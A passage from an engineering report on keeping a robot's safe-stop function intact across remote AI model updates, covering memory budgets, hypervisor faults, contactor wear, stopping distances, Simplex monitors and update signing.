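The best solution to this problem is to enforce a budget on the AI side's memory accesses. Suppose hardware allows the AI side at most 50,000 accesses in any 10 ms, and each can delay the stop program by at most 60 nanoseconds, the time a typical memory bank needs between two unfavourable requests. The total delay is then at most 3 ms. If nothing else slows the stop program, it finishes within 6 ms. Like the proofs of memory separation, this result does not depend on which model is running.

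*A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) formally derives a limit on the interference any competing workload can cause, given a fixed hardware design and fixed rules for which request goes first. Someone still has to show that the real chip meets those conditions.

A memory budget slows the software it limits. At 64 bytes per access, the example budget allows 320 MB per second, so the language model that reads 15.2 GB per token would need about 48 seconds per token. A budget that ignores banks must be set as if all the traffic went to one bank, which can deliver only about 1 GB per second, or 0.5% of the AGX Orin's peak. Sullivan and colleagues needed an even smaller budget, 53 MB per second, to keep the slowdown on a simulated chip to about 10%. Without limits, the slowdown was a factor of 6.2.

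A proposed regulator gives each bank a separate budget. It made typical programs 5.74 times faster than a single overall budget did, while giving nearly the same protection. The AGX Orin has 256 banks. If traffic spread evenly over them, a budget of 320 MB per second for each would allow up to 82 GB per second, and the language model would take only a fifth of a second per token. So far, though, the regulator is a research design for processor cores, not a feature of a robot computer with a GPU.

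A robot maker may not be able to enforce such a memory budget on an existing chip. MemGuard works by pausing processor cores, so it does not limit the GPU. On the DGX Spark, Zhang and Ma found no counters for memory traffic, and the firmware does not enable Arm's standard mechanism for dividing bandwidth. A memory budget also does not stop the clock speed from falling, which requires a separate limit on power. The reply is sound in principle, but a maker who relies on it has to show that the chip enforces the memory budget on everything that uses the memory, including the GPU.

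### Faults injected into hypervisors

All of these experiments assume that the hypervisor works. Engineers test what happens when it doesn't by injecting faults, for example by flipping a bit in a processor register. In *Certify the Uncertified*, Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022) injected faults into Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor that assigns fixed hardware to each compartment. Linux ran on one core of a small computer and a real-time operating system ran on the other, roughly as on the cheaper robot.

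Researchers flipped bits while the Jailhouse hypervisor was handling events from the real-time side. The real-time side usually kept working, but in about 30% of the one-minute tests the fault crashed the whole system. In a few tests, only the real-time side stopped. When the researchers injected more faults at once, the real-time side sometimes failed to start properly, yet Jailhouse listed it as running. A robot that ran its safe stop there and relied on this status would drive without a working stop.

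Each test injected faults repeatedly, at points the researchers had chosen, into a beta version of Jailhouse, so the 30% is not a failure rate. The tests still show that a single fault in a shared hypervisor can disable both sides. This gives designers another reason to add an external watchdog, which does not depend on the hypervisor's status report.

No single test method is enough to establish isolation. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022) reviewed fault injection and other methods and found that none alone covered every part of a partitioning hypervisor. The later Xen study also examined timing, which a test that looks only for crashes would miss.

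### Bit flips in neighbouring memory

Memory cells are packed so tightly that repeatedly accessing one row can change bits in a neighbouring row, an effect called Rowhammer. The memory management unit cannot prevent this because no program has accessed the altered address. If the neighbouring row holds the stop program's scanner readings or the table of memory permissions, another program can corrupt them without breaking an access rule.

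Researchers first found the effect in processors' memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) then demonstrated it in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, where the altered bits reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%. That attack produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction switched off.

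NVIDIA recommends error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, as the main defence. With error correction on, Lin and colleagues still caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on one GPU, and each error left the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also showed that an attacker could take control of the whole system.

These attacks required carefully designed programs, so an ordinary vision model is unlikely to cause such flips by accident. A malicious update is a more realistic concern. The GPUs tested also had their own memory chips, of a different type from those in the Jetson modules, so the numbers may not apply to a robot. As a precaution, the stop program can store each scanner reading twice, once with every bit inverted, and stop the robot if the copies are inconsistent. A separate safety controller with its own memory chips avoids the problem, because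 the model cannot access any memory row next to the controller's data.

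## Effects that pass through the permitted interface

An update can make the robot less safe even when a partition fully protects the stop's memory and timing. The route planner determines where the robot drives and how fast, and therefore how often the stop has to act (the demand rate) and how much distance it needs. This is why ISO/IEC place AI that changes the demand rate at usage level C rather than D. Spoken commands and camera detections can have similar effects.

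### Contactor wear

Each protective stop on the example robot opens the contactors while current is flowing. According to Hauke and colleagues, this pits the contacts, and complete pitting generally welds them together. ISO 13849-1 estimates a contactor's mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) with the formula

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × *n*),

where *n* is the number of operations per year. Contactors reach B10D, the point at which 10% have failed dangerously, after *T* = B10D/*n* years. If they failed at a constant rate λ, then 1 − e^(−λ*T*) = 0.1, so λ is about 0.1/*T*. The MTTFD is 1/λ, which gives the formula.

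A contactor that switches its nominal load has a typical B10D of 1.3 million operations. An earlier edition of the standard used 2 million, based on the assumption that half of all failures were dangerous. The later figure is based on 75%. If the robot works 16 hours a day on 220 days a year, it runs for 3,520 hours a year.

| Average time between stops | Operations per year | MTTFD | Time until 10% have failed |
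|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 21,120 | about 615 years | 62 years |
| 30 seconds | 422,400 | about 31 years | 3.1 years |

If a new planner moves the robot from the first row to the second, the maker could easily overlook the change. The standard's simplified method classes any MTTFD from 30 to 100 years as "high" and, except in Category 4, caps larger values at 100. Both rows are therefore "high", even though the contactors in the second row need replacing after about three years.

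Late replacement is riskier than the MTTFD implies, because contactors fail more often as they wear. Hauke and colleagues illustrate wear with a curve on which the failure rate rises with the square of age. On that curve, more than half of the contactors would fail dangerously within six years, compared with about 18% at a constant rate. The robot's two contactors also wear out together, since every stop opens both. Frequent stops partly offset this risk by giving the controller more chances to detect that one of them has welded.

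The maker can solve this problem for all future planners by having the safety controller count the contactors' operations and block a restart at 1.3 million. The contactors also last 15 times as long if the motors brake the robot before the contactors open, because this reduces the current they switch. Contactors that switch at most about 20% of their rated load have a typical B10D of 20 million operations.

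### Tests and the demand rate

Single-channel Category 2 stops need at least 100 tests per demand so that a test normally finds a failed channel before someone steps in front of the machine.

Let *r* be the number of tests per demand. If failures and demands both occur at random times, the probability that a demand comes before the next test is

1 − *r*(1 − e^(−1/*r*)),

which is close to 1/(2*r*) when *r* is large. Suppose a small cart has a transistor instead of contactors, and its controller tests the channel every 36 seconds by switching the transistor off for a moment.

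| Demands per hour | Tests per demand | Detectable failures that a demand meets first | Test rate under ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5% | Sufficient |
| 4 | 25 | 2% | Sufficient with a 10% allowance |
| 6 | 17 | 3% | Too low |
| 120 | 0.8 | 42% | Too low |

*The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld et al., 2020) explains the allowance in the second row. Designers may use as few as 25 tests per demand if they add 10% to the calculated failure rate. In one example, this raises the rate from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still PL d. The channel in that example has an MTTFD of 100 years, so without effective tests it would fail about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is only PL c.

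A planner that raises the demand rate from four to six per hour does little harm in itself, because only 1% more of the failures meet a demand before a test detects them. But the maker can no longer use the simplified method and needs another calculation, such as the Markov-based formulas in an ISO technical report. At 120 demands per hour, the tests lose much of their value.

For frequently updated machines, DGUV's exception for tests triggered by the demand itself is a better option because it holds at any demand rate. For example, the cart's controller could check at every stop that the motor current has disappeared, and apply a separate brake if it has not. If that takes an extra 50 milliseconds, a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 centimetres further, which the designers have to include in its stopping distance.

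A planner can also trigger the safe stop too rarely. If a better planner avoids people so well that the stop never opens the contactors, a welded contact might go unnoticed for months. The robot should therefore open its contactors at the start of every shift.

### Speed, load and stopping distance

Designers use ISO 13855 to work out how far from a hazard a safeguard must detect a person. The familiar formula was *S* = *K* × *T* + *C*, in which *S* is the distance, *K* is the person's speed, *T* is the time until the machine has stopped and *C* is a supplement. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current version:

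*S* = *K* × *T* + *D* + *Z*.

*D* covers how far someone can reach past the protective device, and *Z* covers effects such as measurement errors and weakening brakes. For walking, *K* is 1.6 metres per second.

ISO added a calculation for mobile machines in the November 2024 edition. If the person's direction of approach is unknown, designers also add the distance that the machine itself travels:

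*M* = *vT* − (*d*/2)*t*² + (*a*/2)*u*².

Here *v* is the machine's speed, *d* its deceleration and *t* its braking time. The last term covers a machine that is still accelerating at rate *a* during the safety system's response time *u*.

At 1.5 metres per second, the example robot stops in 0.8 metres when empty and 1.5 metres with a full pallet. These distances correspond to decelerations of about 1.73 and 0.83 metres per second squared, assuming that the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot is not accelerating. The robot's protective field is 1.2 metres. The last column leaves out *D* and *Z*.

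| Speed and load | Time to stop | Robot's travel (*M*) | Distance needed if a person walks towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s, empty | 0.68 s | 0.39 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s, empty | 0.97 s | 0.80 m | 2.3 m |
| 2.0 m/s, empty | 1.26 s | 1.36 m | 3.4 m |
| 1.5 m/s, full | 1.90 s | 1.50 m | 4.5 m |

If a new planner raises the speed of the empty robot from 1.5 to 2.0 metres per second, the robot can hit someone standing still at the edge of the scanner's field, even though the scanner and contactors work as before. Even at the old speed, the field is too short to protect someone walking towards the robot. A planner that chooses busier walkways would make such encounters more common without changing the robot's speed.

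The safety controller should enforce the speed limit. If only the AI computer enforces it, the maker has to check it again at every release, and a software fault can still remove it. DGUV lists "safely-limited speed" among the safety functions available for motor drives. For this function, the safety controller needs its own speed measurement, typically from sensors called encoders on the motor shaft.

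Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues describe an encoder that produces a sine and a cosine signal. The controller can detect many faults by checking that the squares of the two signals add up to one. This check does not reveal a broken coupling between the encoder and the shaft, but comparing the encoder's output with that of a second, separately coupled encoder does.

Load is harder to handle. The safety controller could always assume a full pallet, which would limit the robot to 1.33 metres per second with a 1.2-metre field and leave no margin. Alternatively, a safety-rated sensor could detect when the robot is empty, which would allow a higher speed. The controller should not rely on the AI computer for this, because one wrong "empty" reading would make the stopping distance nearly twice what the design allowed for.

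### Stop requests and permissions to move

As the AND and OR gates showed, an incorrect stop request usually only wastes time, while a permission to keep moving can override the scanner. On a real robot, it can be hard to tell whether a message is a stop request or a permission to keep moving.

| Message from the AI computer | Effect | What the safety controller should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Person ahead" | Adds a stop | Accept it |
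| "Use a larger protective field" | Stops the robot earlier | Accept it |
| "The object ahead is a vehicle" | May prevent a stop | Stop anyway if the object is in the field |
| "Narrow aisle, use a smaller field" | May prevent a stop | Require confirmation and a low speed |
| "The area is clear, restart" | Starts movement | Check the scanner and any manual reset |

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a learned detector that stops a robot arm when a person approaches, but not when an automated vehicle does. The label "vehicle" therefore permits the arm to keep moving, and if a new model mistook a person pushing a trolley for a vehicle, the arm would not stop. Kurzidem and colleagues treat the detector as part of the safety function, so their design does not rely on a partition.

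AI perception can also shrink a protective field. In a narrow aisle, the example robot would keep stopping because its scanner detects the shelves, so the AI computer might recognize the aisle and request a narrower field. A mistaken request would leave people beside the robot unprotected. As with muting, the safety controller could require confirmation from a safety-rated sensor, in this case one that reads a marker at the aisle's entrance. The controller could then limit the speed to 0.3 metres per second, at which even a fully loaded robot stops within about 8 centimetres.

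Restarting needs similar care. DGUV reports that under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, a manual reset must respond to a change in the signal, so a button that someone has jammed down cannot keep resetting the machine. The edition also requires designers to limit remote access so that someone who hasn't noticed a person in the hazard zone cannot create a dangerous situation. This matters if an AI computer or a distant operator can restart the robot.

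### Simplex and safety envelopes

Engineers can also place a simple monitor between a complex controller and the machine. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems, a complex, high-performance controller runs the machine until the monitor detects that the machine is approaching an unsafe state. The monitor then switches control to a simpler, verified controller. The complex controller can be wrong or change completely without making the machine unsafe, provided that the monitor switches early enough for the simpler controller to reach a safe state.

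A safety envelope wraps several such checks around a learned component. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes one for a robot arm that learned by trial and error to move a workpiece without hitting a worker. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each check raised the share that the robot completed safely, and together they worked better than any one alone. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the learned controller would have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS calls the resulting loss of productivity acceptable but gives no figure.

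Perception Simplex applies the idea to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. Its safety layer uses a conventional algorithm to find obstacles in lidar data. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the learned detector misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

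The example robot's scanner and safety controller work similarly. Both designs are independent of the learned component because they don't use its interpretation of the scene, which is also why they stop for harmless objects.

### Learned outputs in the safety layer

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a safety layer can use some learned outputs without losing its guarantee. The paper represents the system as a graph whose arrows show where a fault could spread, then sorts the learned functions by their position relative to the obstacle detector that the safety layer backs up.

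- **Independent functions**, such as lane detection, have no path to or from the detector. The safety layer may use them.
- **Upstream functions**, such as image preprocessing, feed the detector. The safety layer may not use them, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and its backup.
- **Downstream functions**, such as planning, use the detector's output. Bansal and colleagues exclude these because they would create a loop, which the analysis does not cover.

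The design uses lane detection to divide the road into zones. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away. This is very similar to shrinking a protective field.

Bansal and colleagues prove that if only the obstacle detector fails, the car remains as safe as under Perception Simplex. The guarantee does not cover faulty lane detection. Let *f* be the probability that a lane fault by itself makes the car unsafe, and *g* the probability that an obstacle-detection fault does so without a safety layer. Let *h* be the probability that a lane fault also misleads the safety layer. If both functions fail, the probabilities of an unsafe outcome are:

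| Design | Formula | With *f* = 0.1, *g* = 0.9, *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f* | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f* + *gh* − *fgh* | 0.51 |
| No safety layer | *f* + *g* − *fg* | 0.91 |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but that risk depends heavily on *h*. If every lane fault misleads the safety layer, *h* is 1 and the layer makes the car no safer.

One defense of relying on lane detection compares it to the brakes, which any Simplex design has to assume will work. A faulty lane detector would also endanger the car whether or not the safety layer used it. This defense is reasonable for a car on a road, but the comparison is weaker in a warehouse because brakes have a known failure rate and do not change every month. A slow robot that misjudges the edge of an aisle may only scrape a shelf, but if the safety layer uses the same estimate to shrink the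 protective field, the field could leave out a person.

Remote updates make the double failure more likely. In the main experiment, lane and obstacle detection came from the same end-to-end model, so one retraining could damage both. The two functions are independent in the graph because neither uses the other's output, but their faults may still be correlated.

The simulations show why designers are tempted to use learned outputs anyway. Each design drove ten times towards an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past one in a neighbouring lane. The learned detector failed to detect the obstacle in every run.

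| Design | Collisions, own lane | Routes completed, neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten runs without a collision are weak statistical evidence, since a system that collided in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6% chance of this result. The proof provides most of the support, but it assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. Lane detection also worked in these runs, so they did not test the greatest weakness.

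Communication from the safety layer to the planner is safer. The safety layer can report which constraint a plan violates so that the planner can revise it. The safety layer then checks the new plan and uses its own safe action if that fails too. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way. The learned component cannot relax a constraint, so this approach suits a frequently updated robot much better than letting the AI computer shrink the field.

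### Spoken stops

A spoken "stop" is useful when a worker has both hands full or notices a hazard outside the scanner's plane, such as a load about to hit a shelf. It cannot replace the emergency-stop button, because noise can drown out the word and the speech model may not recognize it in the speaker's accent.

Distance, like background noise, makes a shout harder to detect. In open space, a voice loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a shout from 8 metres reaches the robot about 18 decibels weaker than one from 1 metre. The noise of the robot's own motors stays the same wherever the worker stands. A test with someone standing beside a parked robot is therefore poor evidence that the robot will detect a shout from across a busy hall.

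By a rough calculation, a spoken stop falls far short of a safety function. If workers shout "stop" in a real emergency once every 1,000 operating hours and the robot misses 2% of these shouts, it fails 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. By failure rate alone, the spoken stop would be PL a, while the robot's emergency stop is PL d.

The greater danger is that workers come to rely on the voice command. A worker who has stopped the robot by voice hundreds of times will probably shout first in an emergency. If the robot does not react, the worker may lose a second waiting and another reaching for the stop button, which still works. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 3 metres in that time.

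An update can then weaken the spoken stop even though the speech model improves on average. Suppose the maker tests each model with 950 ordinary commands and 50 shouts recorded in noise:

| Model | Ordinary commands recognized | Shouts recognized | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 902 of 950 | 48 of 50 | 95% |
| New | 931 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 97% |

The new model has a better overall score but misses five times as many shouts. The maker should therefore set a separate limit on missed shouted stop commands at each release. Workers also need to know when voice control is not working. For example, a light on the robot could go out if the speech program crashes.

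A run-time monitor might warn of unfamiliar conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review methods for detecting inputs that differ from a model's training data, such as night-time images given to a vision model trained on daylight images. A similar monitor could turn off the light when the noise is unlike anything in the speech model's training data. But if the monitor comes with the speech model, an update may change both, so adding the monitor doesn't make the spoken stop a safety function.

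A spoken "continue" needs stricter treatment than a spoken "stop", because it permits the robot to move and the robot might pick it up from a conversation between two workers. It should at most resume a job that someone paused by voice, and only if the scanner's field is clear. It should never reset an emergency stop.

### Unnecessary and harmful stops

Since the safety controller can accept any stop request, a cautious maker might let the vision model stop the robot whenever it detects a person. Suppose the model processes ten images per second and wrongly reports a person in one of every 10,000. That causes a false stop about every 17 minutes. If an update raises the error rate to one in 1,000, the robot stops every 100 seconds. At five seconds per stop, it loses about 5% of its working time, even though the model is right 99.9% of the time.

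The model could wait until it has detected a person in three consecutive images. This removes many false stops, though not as many as it would if errors in successive images were independent. It also delays each genuine stop by 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 30 centimetres.

Staff who face constant false stops may ask a technician to shrink the protective fields or leave the muting on. Even a model that only added stops would then have weakened the scanner's protection. DGUV reports that designers have to consider how practical a safety function is in everyday use when they first define it. An update can make a practical function impractical years later, so the maker also needs a limit on false stops at each release.

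Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting a physical action halfway can create new risks. The pallet robot might stop where it blocks a fire exit, or with its load half lifted. Sudden braking can also shift the load. A carton with a coefficient of friction of 0.15 starts to slide when the robot decelerates at about 1.5 metres per second squared, and an almost empty robot brakes harder than that.

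Gill-Lakhowal recommends choosing random moments to withdraw a robot's permission to act and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan. For the pallet robot, the test should include moments when it is on a ramp, in a doorway or partway through lifting a pallet. A new planner may take the robot to places the original tests did not cover, and the maker would then have to repeat the tests there.

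When the AI computer requests a stop, gentle braking with the motors is usually better. The cameras can often detect a person well before the scanner does, which leaves enough distance to slow down without shifting the load. The contactors stay closed, so false stops do not wear them out. If the motors do not slow the robot, or the person comes closer than expected, the scanner still triggers the full stop.

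## Checking the partition at each model release

The safe stop stays unchanged only if the update that delivers a new model does not alter the safety side. The update installer needs extensive access to the robot's storage, so the maker has to protect the safety side at every step from the build server to the restart. The maker also has to check whether the new version breaks any assumption behind the earlier evidence.

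### One update from build to restart

Suppose the maker releases a larger vision model for the example robot. The AI computer has two storage slots. It runs the current version from slot A, which leaves slot B free for the new one.

| Step | What could go wrong | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A packaging mistake adds a safety configuration file | A fixed list of permitted files |
| Signing | A thief with one key can release safety software | A separate key for the safety side |
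| Transfer | The download delays safety messages on a shared network | Direct wires, or downloads only while parked |
| Writing to slot B | The installer overwrites the stop program | Write-protected memory |
| Safe state | The AI computer restarts while the robot is moving | The safety controller confirms the standstill and holds the contactors open |
| Switch-over | A signal line carries a false muting request during the restart | Wiring in which a dead line means "no request" |
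| Self-test | The AI computer wrongly reports that the stop works | The safety side tests itself |
| Rollback | The old AI software meets newer safety settings | A return to a complete, tested combination |

A digital signature lets the robot check that the maker approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the maker signs every file with one key, anyone who can release a speech model can also release a program for the safety controller. The controller should therefore accept only files signed with a separate key, which the safety team keeps offline. According to *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (2023), the US road safety agency NHTSA recommends verifying an update's integrity from its source through delivery to installation.

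With a separate safety controller, the installer can reach the stop program only if the robot's network provides a path. On the cheaper robot with a shared computer, the stop program and the hypervisor's configuration may be on the same storage chip as slot B. On many such chips, the start-up program can lock regions before Linux starts, and they stay locked until the next reset. Writing several gigabytes also puts a load on the shared memory, so if the robot installs updates while it works, the maker's timing tests should include an installation.

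The maker could require a technician to open the housing and turn a key switch before the safety software itself can be changed. No remote fault or attacker can turn the key, but someone has to visit every robot. At half an hour each, 10,000 robots would take 5,000 hours, plus travel. That is reasonable for software that changes every few years, but it delays urgent repairs to the stop. Until a repair is installed, the maker could remotely request a lower speed limit, which the safety controller can accept without risk to its own function.

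ISO 24089, the standard for software updates in road vehicles, divides an update into receipt, installation and activation (ISO, 2023). Each step may need a different safe state, and the standard's example is a vehicle with its motor off and its parking brake on. Similarly, the robot could download a model while it works but activate it only when parked, with no pallet half lifted. A balancing humanoid would have to kneel first. If the stop program shares a computer with the model, a full restart also interrupts the stop program. The interruption is harmless if the contactors open when the program's output disappears and stay open until the program is running again.

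In the self-test, the safety controller opens each contactor in turn and checks that it has opened. On a shared computer, the stop program should also time its own decisions while the new model runs at full load. At one decision every 10 milliseconds, a five-minute test covers 30,000 decisions. This would reveal decisions that are consistently too slow, but probably not a rare delay.

If the test fails, the start-up program goes back to slot A. Secure update systems normally reject older versions, because an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw. The maker therefore needs an exception for the last version that worked on that robot, and should withdraw that exception once the new version has been shown to work.

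### Vehicle rules and update frameworks

Carmakers have formal rules for remote updates, but these do not cover a warehouse robot.

| Document | Scope | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, clause 7.8 | Safety-related software in general | Impact analysis and renewed tests |
| UN Regulation 156 | **Vehicles only** | An audited update process and a record of each update |
| ISO 24089 | **Road vehicles only** | Requirements for update packages and campaigns |
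| TUF | Any software | Separate signing roles |
| Uptane | Designed for road vehicles, but usable elsewhere | Separate approval of files and installations |

The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists the vehicles that UN Regulation 156 covers, including cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, gives the regulation's objective as keeping a vehicle's software in line with its type approval.

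UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle manufacturers to consider whether existing test results still cover a vehicle after an update, and the robot's maker faces the same question. Vehicle manufacturers must also record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed verification. Intecs Solutions (2021) lists further requirements for remote updates, such as restoring the function if an update fails and starting an update only when there is enough power. A robot maker could adopt all of these requirements voluntarily.

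ISO 24089 is the standard closest to the regulation, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. It covers the manufacturer's organization, the servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign, in which the manufacturer selects vehicles, distributes the package and monitors the results. It does not prescribe technologies, so a carmaker could follow it with either kind of partition.

The Update Framework (TUF) is more specific about signing keys. It has four main roles, each with its own keys:

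- **Root** states which keys are valid for the other roles.
- **Targets** signs the list of approved files and their hashes, a kind of checksum.
- **Snapshot** fixes which lists belong together.
- **Timestamp** regularly confirms which snapshot is the latest.

These roles let a robot detect an outdated list or a mixture of lists from different releases. The targets role can also delegate signing authority, so the AI team's key could be valid only for the AI computer's files. The maker could require signatures from two engineers for safety software.

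Uptane extends TUF to vehicles with many control units. One server holds the approved files, and the keys that sign them stay offline. A second server, the director, selects which files each vehicle should install. The vehicle installs a file only if the two servers' records of it match. An attacker who takes over the director therefore cannot introduce new software, but could still choose an unsuitable combination of approved files. Uptane also lets small control units check only the director's signature, but a robot's safety controller should make the full check or accept no remote updates.

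### Impact analysis under IEC 61508

A signature shows where a release came from, but the maker still has to work out what the release affects. *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* (Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues) cites the IEC 61508-4 definition of impact analysis as determining how a change to one function or component will affect others in the same system and in other systems. By this definition, even a change to a model outside the safe-stop function needs at least a short analysis.

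Clause 7.8 of IEC 61508-3 governs changes to safety software. The 61508 Association (2023) describes what assessors should look for:

1. An authorized request states the reasons for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect.
2. An impact analysis identifies the affected software and documents, and the tests to repeat.
3. If the change affects functional safety, the engineers return to the appropriate phase of development, such as the requirements or the design.
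4. They verify the changed and affected modules again, validate the system to the extent that its SIL requires, and run regression tests, which check that existing functions still work.
5. They document the change and the results.

If the analysis shows that a new model does not affect the safe stop, the maker can skip the third and fourth steps for the stop.

The standard leaves the method to the maker. Myklebust and colleagues note that this allows developers and assessors to agree on what each case needs, but leaves companies new to the field "totally in the dark". They also report that inadequate analyses have delayed products by months or even years.

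Their first step is to trace which code, documents, tests and earlier analyses a change affects. For the example robot, the maker could keep a list of everything that the evidence assumes about the AI side. On the cheaper robot, the list might look like this:

- The AI computer draws at most 60 watts.
- The AI side makes at most 50,000 memory accesses in any 10 milliseconds.
- It can write only to its own memory area and the agreed mailbox.
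- It sends only the messages in the interface specification.
- Its route planner causes at most six protective stops per hour.

Much of the analysis is then comparing the new version with the list, and software can do most of that comparison. Making the list complete is the hard part.

Myklebust and colleagues also suggest checking whether the standards have changed since the last analysis. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the main parts of the third edition are likely to appear in 2027, with updated techniques for preventing interference between programs on the same hardware. A maker who relies on logical separation may then have to revise the original argument for it as well as the latest release.

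### Five kinds of change

Which evidence remains valid after an update depends on what changed and on the kind of separation. After every update, the maker also has to check the learned component's behaviour, including how often the robot stops and how many shouted stop commands it misses.

| Change | Separate controller: survives | Separate controller: renew | Shared computer: survives | Shared computer: renew |
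|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | All evidence for the stop hardware and program | Nothing | Memory separation; timing, if the chip enforces a memory budget | Timing under load, if it does not |
| Larger model | Wiring analysis, stop program | Heat and power, unless tests at an enforced limit cover them | Memory separation, if the memory map is unchanged | Timing, heat and clock speed, unless enforced limits cover them |
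| New runtime or GPU driver | Wiring analysis, stop program | Interface tests; heat and power as above | Kernel proof | IOMMU tests, injected faults, timing, interface tests |
| New hypervisor configuration | All evidence for the stop hardware and program | Interface tests, if network access changes | Kernel proof, if its assumptions still hold | Memory map, time slots, injected faults, timing, stop times |
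| New message on the permitted interface | Wiring analysis | Hazard analysis, controller program, interface tests, stop times | Kernel proof | The same, plus access rights to the mailbox |

New parameters can affect timing even if the model stays the same size. A detector that finds 40 objects per image instead of 10 gives the route planner more to do. On a shared computer without an enforced memory budget, this is reason enough to repeat the timing tests.

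Physical separation saves the most work when the driver or the hypervisor changes. On a shared computer, a mistake in the hypervisor's memory map could expose the stop program. That cannot happen on the robot with a separate safety controller, because any hypervisor would run only on the AI computer.

A new message reduces this advantage because engineers also have to change the safety controller's program. To add the request for a smaller protective field in narrow aisles, for example, they have to analyze the request's hazards, change the program and retest it. This is a modification of safety software under clause 7.8, even if the request arrives over a separate cable.

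Many releases combine several changes, and the maker then has to renew the evidence for each of them. If every monthly model comes with a new GPU driver, the maker of a shared computer has to repeat the IOMMU tests and fault injection 12 times a year. Releasing drivers only twice a year would reduce this to two times, but known security flaws in the drivers would stay unpatched for longer.

### The evidence pack for a release

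Each release needs a set of records that lets someone else check the maker's conclusion. For the example robot, it might contain:

| Evidence | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the safety program and scanner settings | They match the approved values |
| Compatibility of versions | The list of tested combinations includes this hardware, safety software and AI software |
| Timing under load, on a shared computer | Every stop decision takes less than 10 ms, with the new model and with stress programs |
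| Interface tests | No late, corrupted or badly timed message prevents a stop |
| Injected faults | The stop still works when the AI software crashes, loops or tries to write outside its memory |
| Stop times | From 1.5 m/s, the empty robot stops within 0.97 seconds and 0.8 metres |
| Stop rate | At most six protective stops per hour on a standard route |

A cryptographic hash detects deliberate changes as well as the accidental ones that a simple checksum catches, because nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. The maker should read the hashes from the robot after installation, since hashes of the files on the build server would not reveal an installer's mistakes. If the AI computer collects the hashes, a fault in it could cause it to report outdated ones, so it is safer for the safety controller to show its hash on its own display or sign it with its own key.

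The hash can also reveal an unintended change in the tools. If the AI team and the safety team share a compiler, a new compiler version may produce different machine code from the same stop program. The companion checklist from The 61508 Association (2023) therefore places the software and all development and test tools under version control. Andreasyan and colleagues list requalifying the compiler among the recurring tasks after vehicle updates.

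The number of version combinations grows quickly. For example, three hardware versions, four safety configurations and five AI releases make 60 combinations. Supporting only the two latest AI releases would reduce this to 24. *Using Multi-Viewpoint Contracts for Negotiation of Embedded Software Updates* (2016) proposes formal checks on the machine itself, because laboratories cannot test every combination. A robot with older hardware could then reject a model whose declared memory needs exceed its limit. The checks must cover function, timing and security with the machine's limited computing power, and they depend on accurate declarations.

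Engineers can also start with the tests most likely to reveal a problem. CRISP, a method from *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026), reuses safety margins measured before an update. If the robot previously stopped 2 centimetres short of its limit on a ramp and 30 centimetres short on a level floor, engineers would test the ramp first. The method assumes that the old margins still indicate how the robot will behave after the update. A new planner that takes corners faster might make a previously easy test the hardest, so the method is better for ordering tests than for deciding which to skip.

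The pass criteria should stay fixed. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from a UK engineering institution, suggests automated regression tests against the original criteria. Suppose the maker instead accepts any release that slows the stop program by no more than 5% from the previous release. A stop program that initially takes 6 milliseconds could then exceed its 10-millisecond limit at the eleventh release, even though every release passed.

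Stop tests are weak evidence about rare failures. If 59 test stops all stay within the limit, this shows with 95% confidence only that at least 95% of stops under those conditions would. That still allows one stop in 20 to be late, which is unacceptable for a safe stop. The tests can detect gross mistakes, such as a wrong brake setting, but evidence that rare failures are unlikely enough has to come from the unchanged safety program, the hardware analysis and the enforced limits.

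### What a staged release can detect

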